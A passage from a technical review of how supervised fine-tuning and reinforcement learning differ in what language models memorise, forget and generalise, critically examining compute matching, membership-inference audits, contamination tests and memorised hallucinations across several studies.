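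The last column suggests that much of this forgetting was not selective. With the weakest penalty, the model also lost more than half of its accuracy on ordinary code completion. At least in this experiment, a developer could not use this setting to remove private data without seriously damaging the model.

The full examples behaved differently from the paths. Even with the strongest penalty, more than half of the 319 lines no longer counted as memorised, although recall of the paths did not change and benchmark accuracy rose slightly. The reason for the difference is unclear, but some outputs may have moved just past the 0.1 cut-off.

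A missed match also does not prove that the model has forgotten the text. All these tests use greedy decoding, and Xiong and colleagues cite work in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage. Later work found that reinforcement learning made some older memories easier to extract.

### Whether the compute was equal

Pappu and colleagues do not claim to have used equal compute. In the final version, Pappu and colleagues mention cost only when they advise developers to weigh the "computational burden of RLHF" against the memorisation risk of direct preference learning. The appendices give these details for the two models in the headline comparison, which the paper labels FT.3 and RLFT.2:

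| Setting | SFT model (FT.3) | Reinforcement learning model (RLFT.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Gemini Nano-1 after code pretraining | The control model, after 9 more epochs of SFT |
| Test data | 6,554 programs | Prompts of the same programs |
| Public data | Slice of 300,000 programs | Slice of 125,000 programs, for prompts |
| Epochs | 18 | 10.8 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.000003 |
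| Hardware | 256 TPU v4 chips | 256 TPU v5e chips |
| Steps, batch size and running time | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rollouts per prompt | Does not apply | Not reported |

These details do not show that the compute budgets were equal, and the reported settings differ widely. If an epoch is one pass over the test and public data together, the SFT model processed about four times as many examples as the reinforcement learning model processed prompts. But each prompt required at least one rollout and a score, so the reinforcement learning run could still have used more compute, especially with several rollouts per prompt. The runs used equal numbers of chips, but the chips were of different types and the running times are missing, so the chip counts do not show whether compute was equal. Shumailov and Hayes may have known from working on the study that the budgets matched, but a reader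 cannot check this.

The learning rates may matter more than the compute. The SFT rate was between about 1,700 and 3,300 times the reinforcement learning rate, but the two methods may have used different optimisers, so this ratio does not measure how much more SFT changed the weights. A comparison within SFT is more informative. The control model trained for 9 epochs at rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001, while the SFT model in the headline comparison trained for twice as many epochs at rates 100 to 1,000 times higher.

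The headline SFT model was also worse than the control at writing code. It filled in 51.2% of the missing lines on the benchmark, against the control's 70.8%, and solved 6.7% of the problems on HumanEval, a test of writing whole functions, against 18.3%. Overfitting could explain both these lower scores and the high memorisation rate. The poor scores are puzzling because Pappu and colleagues write that they chose learning rates by validation loss and HumanEval results. They report no SFT run on the test programs with the control's milder settings, so it is unclear how much an ordinary SFT run would have memorised.

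The 17.6% is unstable across SFT runs. In the experiment on survival, the SFT model memorised 319 lines, only 9% of the full examples. It trained on the same test programs for the same 18 epochs, with the same range of learning rates, but on a different and smaller slice of public code. Using this run as the baseline would make the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning about tenfold instead of twentyfold. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise found that the same number of repetitions could produce very different levels of memorisation, depending on the rest of the training set.

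The choice of control probably raises the SFT and IPO rates as well. Strictly, counterfactual memorisation compares a model with one that trained on everything except a single example, but here the controls trained on none of the test programs. Gemini Ultra wrote those programs from a list of 163 tasks, so there are about 40 programs for each task. A model that had trained on the other 39 or so programs for a task might complete a line correctly because it had learned the conventions of `legitimate_crypto`, which the control could not have learned.

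One of the lines that Pappu and colleagues print as memorised checks whether an algorithm is in a list called `legitimate_crypto.v2.SUPPORTED_ALGORITHMS`. The target and the model's output differ only in whether they include `v2.`, so their edit distance is 0.05, which counts as a match. But a model familiar with the library could plausibly have written the rest of the line without remembering this particular program.

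The reinforcement learning result is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark table contains two versions of RLFT.2 and Pappu and colleagues do not state which one produced the 0.9%. One version filled in 71.1% of the missing lines, almost the same as its starting point, so training may have changed it very little. The other filled in only 39.4%, so it may have failed to reproduce some lines because it had become bad at completing code. The table also gives the nearly unchanged version a KL strength of 0.0005, even weaker than the one that made the model answer every prompt with `#`, so the two labels may be the wrong way round.

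The main problem with using this comparison to support the general claim is that only the SFT model ever received the missing lines, and better-matched settings would not fix that. The twentyfold gap mainly shows that a model rarely memorises text it has not been given. It does not show that reinforcement learning leads a model to memorise less of the text it reads or writes during training.

### How far the results generalise

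Pappu and colleagues say their conclusions are robust across datasets, tasks and model sizes, and their evidence for reinforcement learning is good. They replaced the reward model with Gemini Nano-1, which is about eight times larger, and the language model with Gemini Pro. Recall of prompts rose slightly but stayed below 1% on the test programs, the public code-completion dataset CodeXGLUE, and the general instructions in LIMA. Recall of the reward model's data also remained rare on the test programs, CodeXGLUE, and Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

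Two of the three tests of the reward model's data were easier to pass than the original experiment, because reinforcement learning did not use the prompts from the reward model's examples. It used prompts from a different part of the dataset for CodeXGLUE, and from LIMA for the Anthropic preferences. This left even less opportunity for the reward model's examples to leak. Only the test with the original programs used the same prompts for the reward model and reinforcement learning.

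The larger experiments also have no matching SFT runs. They confirm that reinforcement learning left little recall under several conditions, but not that SFT would have left much more. The gap between the methods could be larger or smaller than twentyfold with Gemini Pro instead of Gemini Nano-1, or with ordinary instructions instead of synthetic code.

These gaps affect the paper's practical advice less than its general claim. A company with sensitive preference data can use it to train a reward model or to train the language model directly. The reward model exposed the full examples much less than SFT or IPO did, and the run with 177 passes suggests that this was not just the result of too little training. This finding about where to use preference data in a pipeline would hold even if SFT and reinforcement learning memorised their prompts equally well.

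## Equal compute, equal data and equal repetition

Even if the two runs in the code-completion study had used equal compute, the comparison would depend on how that compute was used in SFT. Reinforcement learning uses far more compute per example, so an SFT run with the same total compute can either repeat each example many more times or train on many more examples. These two choices affect memorisation very differently.

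### What one pass costs

A model with N parameters uses about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradient takes about another 4N, so training takes about 6N operations per token. Chu and colleagues use this rule to estimate the compute used in their runs.

For a problem with a 100-token prompt and a 500-token response, one SFT pass takes 600 × 6N = 3,600N operations. In a GRPO pass with eight rollouts of the same length, the model generates the rollouts and then trains on them. If the recipe includes a KL penalty, the reference copy of the model also processes them.

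| Part of the GRPO pass | Tokens | Operations per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rollouts | 4,800 | 2N | 9,600N |
| Reference copy | 4,800 | 2N | 9,600N |
| Training | 4,800 | 6N | 28,800N |
| Whole pass | | | 48,000N |

The GRPO pass costs as much as 13.3 SFT passes. For other settings,

cost of one GRPO pass, in SFT passes ≈ G × (c/6) × (L_rollout / L_SFT)

where G is the number of rollouts per prompt, c is 10 with a reference copy and 8 without one, and the two lengths include the prompt. Dropping the KL penalty lowers the figure from 13.3 to 10.7. Rollouts of 2,000 tokens instead of 500 raise it to 47, and 64 rollouts per prompt, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, raise it to 107. These figures count operations, not hours. The gap in running time is usually larger, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time.

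Masking the prompt hardly changes the compute SFT needs. The model still has to process the prompt, and the gradient from the response still flows back through it, so the mask saves little more than the loss calculation for 100 tokens. If a masked and an unmasked run make the same number of passes over the same data, they match in compute, data and repetitions. Furukawa and Oprea's comparison of masked and unmasked SFT is therefore much easier to interpret than any comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning.

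### Ways to spend the difference

Suppose a developer makes ten GRPO passes over 1,000 problems, at the cost above. This uses as much compute as 133 SFT passes over the same problems. At least three SFT runs would match it:

| SFT run with equal compute | Different problems | Repetitions of each |
|---|---|---|
| Same problems, more passes | 1,000 | 133 |
| Same number of passes, more problems | 13,300 | 10 |
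| One pass | 133,000 | 1 |

The run with 133 repetitions would almost certainly memorise more of each problem than the run with one repetition. The attack by Hayes and colleagues also worked better after two passes over half a dataset than after one pass over all of it.

A study that fixes the dataset and equalises compute therefore gives SFT about 13 repetitions for each one in reinforcement learning. SFT would probably memorise more even if the two methods stored the same amount per repetition. The claim that reinforcement learning memorises less "with the same compute budget" could be true because of the extra repetitions alone.

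It is also unclear what counts as a repetition. In one GRPO pass with eight rollouts, the model trains on eight sequences that all begin with the same prompt. At equal compute, the prompt takes part in about 13 gradient calculations under SFT and eight under GRPO, a much smaller gap than the 13 to one ratio of passes. But the eight GRPO calculations belong to a single update, and their effects on the prompt partly cancel because the advantages add up to zero.

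Experiments can match how often SFT and GRPO use a prompt, but not how often they repeat a response. Thirteen SFT passes train the model on the same 500-token response 13 times. In GRPO, the model trains on eight different rollouts per prompt and generates new ones in the next pass, so a response is repeated only if the model keeps generating it.

### A comparison with equal repetitions

Dai and colleagues matched passes over the data and let compute differ. They chose 128 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 that Qwen2-7B solved in some but not all of 32 attempts. They mixed 64 of these (the members) with 576 other problems for GRPO training and held out the remaining 64. Each step used 64 prompts, so ten steps made one pass. They compared the model after 10 and 20 GRPO steps with the same model after one and two epochs of SFT.

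They ran membership inference on the reference solutions using two scores. The first was the model's loss on the solution, and the second was Min-k%, which uses only the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities.

| Model | AUROC from loss | AUROC from Min-k% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| SFT, one epoch | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| SFT, two epochs | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
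| RLVR, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

After two passes of RLVR, the attack still did no better than guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the change in AUROC under RLVR ran from −0.009 to +0.016, so a larger sample would probably reveal a small effect at most.

More repetitions cannot explain the SFT result, because both methods had the same number. Reinforcement learning did not have less compute either. Dai and colleagues give no compute figures, but with 32 rollouts per prompt, each RLVR pass would use as much compute as 43 SFT passes without a reference copy of the model, or 53 with one, if the rollouts were about as long as the reference solutions. Matching that compute would have given SFT dozens more epochs. Its AUROC was already 0.908 after the second epoch, so the gap between the methods would probably have widened.

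The RLVR run was strong enough to change the model. Its average accuracy on the training prompts rose from 54.9% in the first pass to 71.8% in the second, and 59 of the 64 members contributed to at least one update. The loss on members' reference solutions rose by 0.24 nats after one pass and 0.56 after two, whereas SFT lowered it. The loss rose by almost the same amount for the held-out problems, presumably because the model came to favour its own way of writing solutions over that of the reference solutions, whether or not a problem was in the training set.

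This is good evidence that training with a checker of final answers does not teach a model the wording of a solution. But as in the code-completion study, only SFT trained on the tested text, so the result is much weaker evidence about text that both methods use. Measuring the loss on the problem statements, which the model reads under both methods, would be more informative. RLVR did leave some trace of these problems in the model's behaviour, since the model became better at solving the members than the held-out problems.

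The size of the SFT effect is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues do not report the learning rate for SFT or whether they masked the problem statements. In another of their experiments, which used a different model and olympiad problems, the loss-based AUROC after SFT was only 0.61, so a jump to 0.908 in two epochs may be unusual.

Their results also don't support a general rule about reinforcement learning, because their reconstruction attacks, which use it too, did affect members and other problems differently. They conclude that the effect depends on how much the training signal relies on the member's own text. This conclusion fits the bit count for rewards better than a simple division between SFT and reinforcement learning does.

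### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In the best-known comparison, Chu and colleagues held compute equal, by their own estimate, but they tested performance under changed rules, not recall. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B initial SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO. Besides the card game, they used V-IRL, a navigation task built on real street views, in which the model reads directions such as "turn left at the next intersection" and chooses each move. During training it chose among compass directions, such as north and northeast. When the rule changed at test time, the options were left, right, slightly left and slightly right.

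They also changed what the model sees. In these tests, the card game switched from black suits to red, and the navigation task from New York to cities around the world. The pattern was the same in every case:

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
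| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The figures for new directions show the share of correct moves. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, so its percentages correspond to three completed routes before training, 14 after reinforcement learning and two after SFT. The gain from reinforcement learning is large, but SFT lowered the count by only one route.

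The largest fall, from 80.8% to 1.3%, is probably not due to recall of particular routes. A model that still answers "north" when the options are left and right gets almost every move wrong. Chu and colleagues describe this kind of failure when they apply reinforcement learning to a badly overfitted SFT checkpoint, which keeps to the training rule. A model could also memorise all 1,000 training routes and still adapt to new directions.

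By their estimate, each training token takes 6N operations under SFT and 6N + 2Nλ under reinforcement learning. The extra 2Nλ is for generation, where λ is the amount of text processed during generation per training token. They estimate λ at 6 for the card game and 5.1 for navigation, so a token of reinforcement learning takes 18N or 16.2N operations. At equal compute, SFT therefore trained on about three times as many tokens in the card game and 2.7 times as many in navigation. Some of SFT's failure on new rules may come from this longer training on a narrow task.

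The estimate may be too high because it multiplies the length of the input by the length of the output, as if the model processed the whole input again for every token it wrote. Generation software normally stores the results of processing the input and reuses them. If the software used in these runs did so, the reinforcement learning runs used less compute than the SFT runs.

The two methods also differed in the attempts they allowed during training. In the card game, the reinforcement learning model could make up to five attempts at each hand. A checker gave feedback after each attempt, and the test also allowed several attempts. The main SFT datasets contained only answers that were correct at the first attempt. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts during reinforcement learning at a fixed compute budget, the gain under the new card values was 0.48 percentage points with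 one attempt and 5.99 with ten. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from learning to revise answers.

They partly addressed this objection by training another SFT model on sequences that included mistakes and the checker's messages. That model still lost accuracy under the new rule, so lack of exposure to mistakes does not fully explain why SFT failed. Reinforcement learning failed completely when they applied it to the base model without initial SFT, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. Their result is therefore about which method should follow an initial round of SFT.

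### Giving SFT as many responses

Hou and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind usually give SFT too little data. With the same set of prompts, GRPO might generate and train on eight rollouts per prompt, while SFT trains on a single correct response.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems from *DAPO* and tested it on twelve reasoning tasks outside mathematics. GRPO raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then built SFT datasets that matched the GRPO run in four different ways:

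| Matched to the GRPO run | SFT examples | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | About 15,000 | Below GRPO |
| Prompts that GRPO solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than with all prompts |
| Number of correct rollouts | About 39,000 | Slightly below GRPO |
| Total number of rollouts | About 138,000 | About equal to GRPO |

The largest dataset includes about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers, and adding them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that these responses still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rarer solution methods, which the trained models then used more often on other tasks.

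SFT did better than GRPO when trained on the best mixture of responses from two models, but this result is less secure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best mixture took 90% of its responses from the model already trained with GRPO and 10% from a larger model. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and SFT averaged 42.6 against 42.5 for GRPO, effectively a tie. The best proportion was known only after testing, so it's safer to conclude that SFT matched GRPO than that it did better.

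Matching the total number of rollouts also roughly matches the compute used in the training step, at 6N FLOPs per token for both methods, but not the compute used to obtain the text. To build even the smaller datasets with one response per prompt, Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 rollouts for each question. For a 600-token example and a generating model of the same size, 128 attempts would use as much compute as 43 SFT passes. Most responses in the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the full compute for that SFT run includes a GRPO run. Counting the whole process instead of only the training step could therefore change which method appears to have used more compute.

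*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that a model's performance outside its training subject can fall early in SFT and then recover with longer training. A comparison that stops early may therefore measure SFT at its low point. But longer training on the same examples would normally increase recall of them, so the training length that is fairest to SFT in a test of generalisation may put it at the greatest disadvantage in a test of memorisation.

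Neither reply measured recall. Training once on each of eight different responses to a prompt probably leads to less recall of any one response than training eight times on the same one, but the prompt appears eight times in both cases. An SFT dataset built to match reinforcement learning could therefore reduce recall of responses without reducing recall of prompts.

### Forgetting at similar accuracy

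Two further studies compare the methods by what the model loses during training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how well a model keeps its earlier skills when it reaches a given accuracy on a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. SFT and GRPO used the same prompts, and GRPO had no KL penalty. They compared the best trade-off each method achieved across dozens of runs with different settings.

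With GRPO, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier skills, most severely in mathematics. GRPO preserved more even though it used far more compute. SFT ran for one or two epochs, while GRPO made one pass with 64 rollouts per prompt. If responses and rollouts were equally long, that pass used about as much compute as 85 SFT passes.

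Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far each method moves the model's outputs from their starting distribution. This shift, measured as KL divergence on the new task, predicted forgetting well in a small image network (R² = 0.96) and less closely in the language models (R² = 0.71). The image task shows why the source of the training labels matters. The network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. Suppose its correct answers for an image are initially split equally between 4 and 8. An SFT dataset that labels every even digit 0 forces the network to abandon both answers. If the dataset keeps the equal split, the network only has to stop giving wrong answers.

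SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when its labels were correct but as close as possible to the network's initial outputs. SFT on outputs from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. How much a run disturbs a model therefore depends more on the text in the dataset than on whether the run uses SFT.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with equal numbers of epochs. They trained Llama and Qwen models for two epochs on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), and measured the average loss on other tasks. The SFT responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

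| Model and task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

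All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement. SFT gained more accuracy than GRPO when the new task was IFEval and much less when it was Countdown, so larger gains on the new task cannot explain why SFT lost more elsewhere. With five rollouts and a KL penalty, each GRPO pass used about as much compute as 8.3 SFT passes. In a test of SFT on a model's own correct responses, more training did not close the gap. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy even after ten epochs.

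Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler form of reinforcement learning, without GRPO's advantage estimates, learned less but still forgot little. Training on fresh text from the current model mattered most. SFT on correct responses from the initial model caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the current model generated a new set of responses at the start of each epoch.

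This is plausibly connected to memorisation, although they did not test it. A fixed set of responses repeats the same wording in every epoch. Regenerating the responses varies the wording, so it should reduce both forgetting and recall of any single response.

They are less convinced that KL divergence explains the difference. Across their small models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU, SFT on the model's own responses gave a KL divergence of 3.0 and lowered scores on other tasks by 14.0 points. SFT on the larger model's responses gave a higher divergence of 9.2 but lowered those scores by only 11.9 points.

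A small KL divergence would not rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues estimated it on 100 examples from the evaluation set, where a few memorised training examples would not show up. Less forgetting can also be a drawback for privacy, since a method that preserves earlier skills may also preserve memorised text. Pappu and colleagues found this for many of the lines their model had memorised during SFT.

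### What each study held equal

None of these studies compares recall of prompts after masked SFT with recall after reinforcement learning on the same prompts at equal compute. A good test would include at least two masked SFT runs, one with as many passes over the prompts as the reinforcement learning run and one with the same compute. The difference between the two SFT runs would show how much of any gap between SFT and reinforcement learning comes from repetition alone.

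| Study | Equal between the methods | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furukawa and Oprea | Data, passes and almost all compute (masked and unmasked SFT) | Extraction of prompts | Masking removed about half to three-quarters of the increase from tuning |
| Pappu and colleagues | Test programs; no evidence of equal compute | Recall of missing lines, which only SFT trained on | 17.6% after SFT, 0.9% after RLHF |
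| Dai and colleagues | Passes over the member problems | Membership inference on reference solutions, which only SFT trained on | AUROC of 0.908 after SFT, 0.494 after RLVR |
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint and estimated compute | Accuracy after a change of rules or images | Rose with reinforcement learning, fell with SFT |
| Hou and colleagues | Prompts and total rollouts, in the closest match | Accuracy on reasoning outside mathematics | About equal |
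| Shenfeld and colleagues | Prompts and approximate accuracy on the new task | Loss of earlier skills | Much smaller with GRPO |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts and epochs | Loss of earlier skills | Much smaller with GRPO |

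## What models trained with reinforcement learning keep of their prompts and outputs

Most of the comparisons so far tested recall of reference solutions or missing lines, which reinforcement learning never trains a model to write. The training questions are a better test because they are in the model's input at every step. Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B could reproduce some of its training questions word for word. This model comes from applying PPO directly to a Qwen2.5 base model, with no SFT stage, so any recall of the questions must come from reinforcement learning or pretraining.

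Barbero and colleagues gave the model only the opening of its prompt template, a few lines of instructions to reason before answering, ending with "This is the problem:". In 100,000 samples, the model consistently wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions were exact copies of training questions. The one they print is to find the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2)/(2 + 3z), and the model's answer also matched the one in the training data. They do not report how many exact copies they found, so the frequency of verbatim recall is unknown.

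This copy is unlikely to be a coincidence. A model that had learned only the form of such questions would have to guess seven numbers. If it had a one in ten chance of guessing each, it would match a particular question once in ten million attempts, and even less often if the signs and wording also had to match. Accidental matches are more likely when a large training set offers many questions to match, but mainly for short questions with one or two numbers.

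Barbero and colleagues also measured the probability of each of the 142,770 training questions before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more probable, some rising from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This millionfold increase needs only a modest change per token. In a 50-token question, the average probability of a token would rise from about 0.60 to 0.79. The paper does not specify which text, if any, preceded the questions in this measurement. If it was the template, such a question would appear after it about once on average in 100,000 samples, whereas before reinforcement learning the chance of finding it in that many samples would have been one in a million.

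### Possible causes of the increase

Barbero and colleagues leave the mechanism open. At least four hypotheses fit their results, and more than one may be right.

Training on rollouts may make the question more probable because the gradients happen to align, as in the paper's derivation for masked prompts. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO, which lacks the group average that should let GRPO cancel this effect more exactly.

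The rollouts may also have repeated the questions. In the printed example, the model's reasoning begins by restating the whole polynomial division. If it did the same during training, the restated question counted towards the loss, although the results of Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that models retain little from such copying.

A third possibility is that the model adapted to the style of the questions, which would make similar questions more probable whether or not they were in the training set.

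Finally, the questions may already have been in Qwen's pretraining data, in which case reinforcement learning might have made existing memories easier to extract without creating new ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to this general kind of data contamination.

Each hypothesis predicts something different:

| Hypothesis | Expected result if it is right |
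|---|---|
| Aligned gradients | Trained questions gain more than unseen questions of the same kind, even if no rollout repeats them |
| Rollouts that restate the question | The largest gains are for questions that successful rollouts copied |
| Adaptation to the template or style | Unseen questions of the same kind gain as much as trained ones |
| Questions in the pretraining data | The base model can already complete the questions, and questions written after its training cutoff gain less |

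Barbero and colleagues report likelihoods only for training questions. Without a control group of similar questions that the model never trained on, the increase in likelihood does not establish counterfactual memorisation. The exact copy of a long question is stronger evidence of memorisation, but the model could have memorised the question in either stage of training.

### Detecting a training question from behaviour

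A model may respond differently to a question it trained on, even if it cannot write that question from memory. Liu and colleagues use this difference in DIBA (Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing), which tests whether a developer used a given question for RLVR. The auditor samples eight responses to the question from the trained model and eight from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, then measures two signals.

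One signal is the change in success. If the earlier checkpoint solved a problem in two of eight attempts and the trained model solves it in seven, the problem is more likely to have been in the training set than one that stayed at two. The other signal is how far training has shifted the probabilities of the tokens in the trained model's responses. The main measure averages the following quantity over the tokens:

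r − ln r − 1, where r = P_ref / P

Here P is a token's probability under the trained model and P_ref is its probability under the earlier checkpoint. The result is zero if the probability has not changed. If it has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, r = P_ref/P is 0.25 and the result is 0.64. The average estimates the KL divergence between the two models. A classifier trained on questions that the auditor knows to be inside or outside the training set then combines both signals.

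Liu and colleagues tested the audit on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which they trained on competition mathematics problems with either GRPO or the method from *DAPO*. They compared the audit with 13 versions of likelihood-based tests, which score the reference solution or the model's own responses. They also grouped the problems by how often the model solved them before and after training.

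| AUROC | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best likelihood-based test | 0.588 | 0.606 | 0.598 | 0.645 |
| DIBA, all problems | 0.713 | 0.835 | 0.749 | 0.819 |
| Always solved, before and after | 0.551 | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0.485 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.687 | 0.559 | 0.661 | 0.528 |
| All other problems | 0.765 | 0.912 | 0.877 | 0.937 |

Problems that the model already solved every time are nearly impossible to detect. The GRPO formula predicts this, since such problems add nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. Problems that the model never solved were easier to detect after GRPO than after DAPO, possibly because DAPO discards groups in which every rollout fails, whereas the KL penalty in the GRPO runs still acted on them.

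The audit mostly ranks problems and seldom identifies a training problem with confidence. When Liu and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 7% to 15% of the training problems. With 508 test problems, that rate means less than one false alarm, so the problems it found are essentially those that scored higher than every problem outside the training set. The likelihood-based tests found at most 1.6%. False alarms came mainly from easy problems that the model solved more reliably after training, even though it had not trained on them.

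These models had also trained on each problem far more often than most of the models discussed so far. The runs lasted 60 epochs with 16 rollouts per prompt, or up to 960 rollouts per problem. Early in training, the audit did no better than chance. It improved as the gap in accuracy between training problems and held-out problems widened, so it detects how much the model has specialised in its training problems. The audit would probably work less well on a model trained for only a few epochs.

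In a further test on 2,000 problems from the original MATH training set, detection was almost perfect. But the two halves may not have been equally hard. At the start of the DAPO run on the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 54.1% on the training problems and 37.9% on the held-out ones. On a set of paraphrased problems, where accuracy was nearly equal at the start, detection was much weaker. Some of the near-perfect result may therefore be due to the difference in difficulty rather than to training.

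Dai and colleagues found a similar but less certain trace after only two passes. They sampled 32 answers to each of 64 training problems and 64 held-out problems. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was 14.1% on the training problems and 13.2% on the held-out problems. Afterwards, it was 17.0% and 8.8%, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap was 0.8 to 15.9 points. More than half of the growth came from lower accuracy on the held-out problems, so the result depends heavily on whether that drop was due to chance. Likelihood-based attacks on the same problems stayed at chance level.

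### Detection without the earlier checkpoint

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require the model from before reinforcement learning, which an outsider may not have. It needs only the trained model's responses and its probabilities for each token. The test relies on the fact that reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of solutions a model writes. The tester first obtains the model's most probable solution to a problem, then includes that solution in a new prompt and asks for a different one. If the model's uncertainty rises and falls at the same points in both solutions, the test flags the problem as likely training data. The test lowers its similarity score when the solutions differ in length, for example multiplying it by 0.8 when they are 400 and 500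 tokens long.

To evaluate this test, Tao and colleagues added half of the problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, a demanding school mathematics competition, to a much larger reinforcement learning dataset. They also used computer-generated logic puzzles to avoid contamination from pretraining. Older methods performed close to chance, and the new test improved on them by up to 30% in AUROC. But the AIME samples are very small. Each year has 30 problems, so a comparison involves 15 that were in the training set and 15 that were not. With groups that small, a test no better than chance would reach an AUROC above 0.6 about one time in six.

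Hidden states can also provide evidence that a model trained on a particular question. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) generates similar questions, then blanks out the key information in both the original and the similar ones. It treats a larger change in the model's hidden states for the original as a sign that the model trained on it. Two other measures track the direction of the change and how much the hidden states vary when the question is reworded. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.80 on LIMR, an openly released reasoning model.

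That figure may be too optimistic. For each model, Gwak and colleagues compared 30 olympiad-level problems from its training data with 30 problems from AIME 2026. The two groups also differ in source and age, so the score may partly reflect those differences. Comparing each question with similar generated ones reduces their effect but may not remove it. A cleaner test would draw both groups at random from the same collection, as Liu and colleagues and Dai and colleagues tried to do.

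### Memorising its own mistakes

If reinforcement learning makes models memorise new text, that text should be easiest to find among the rollouts, because the loss includes no other text. Morris and colleagues expected the random details of individual rollouts to cancel out over time. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested a similar idea by tracking false statements that models made while reasoning.

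An outcome-based reward can reinforce such statements because it depends only on the final answer. In the paper's illustration, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona while reasoning, withdraws the claim, and then correctly gives Mount Everest as its answer. The checker marks the rollout correct, so GRPO reinforces the false claim along with the answer.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models with GRPO for one epoch, using 3,609 questions each from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about particular articles and stories. The models had already learned these texts through further pretraining. For each training question with a suitable rollout, a larger model extracted a false statement from one correct rollout and made it one of four options in a multiple-choice question. The memorisation score is the average rate at which later checkpoints choose that option,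 minus the rate just before the update. If a model chose the false statements 40% of the time before the updates and 45% afterwards, the score would be 5 points.

Statements in rewarded rollouts scored 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set. The second group served as a control because training can make a model more confident in general. All six models showed the gap on both datasets. In a separate measurement, the probability of the rewarded statements rose sharply right after the update, with no comparable rise for the control group.

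Withdrawing a false claim did not stop the model from memorising it. On TriviaQA, the scores for withdrawn and uncorrected claims differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. The update gives the correction and the mistake equal weight. Memorisation was also generally stronger for harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because a correct rollout has a larger advantage when few others in its group are correct.

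A weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) reduced the average score on QuALITY only slightly, from 5.66 to 5.14 points. The models also largely retained the false statements through a second epoch. In another version of the test, the right answer was "None of the above", and the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the updates.

These small changes in a multiple-choice test do not show that a model would volunteer the false statement in ordinary use. They also do not show recall of exact wording, because the test covers the content of a claim. A model that makes a mistake in one rollout may repeat it in several others for the same question, so the score is not necessarily the effect of a single rewarded passage. Even so, one epoch left a measurable and lasting trace. The false claims did not cancel completely, although random details may often do so, as Morris and colleagues expect.

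The privacy risk depends on where a rollout's content comes from. An invented fact about Mount Everest reveals no one's private information, but rewarding a rollout that reproduces a private record could strengthen the model's recall of that record.

### Whether training on its own samples protects a model

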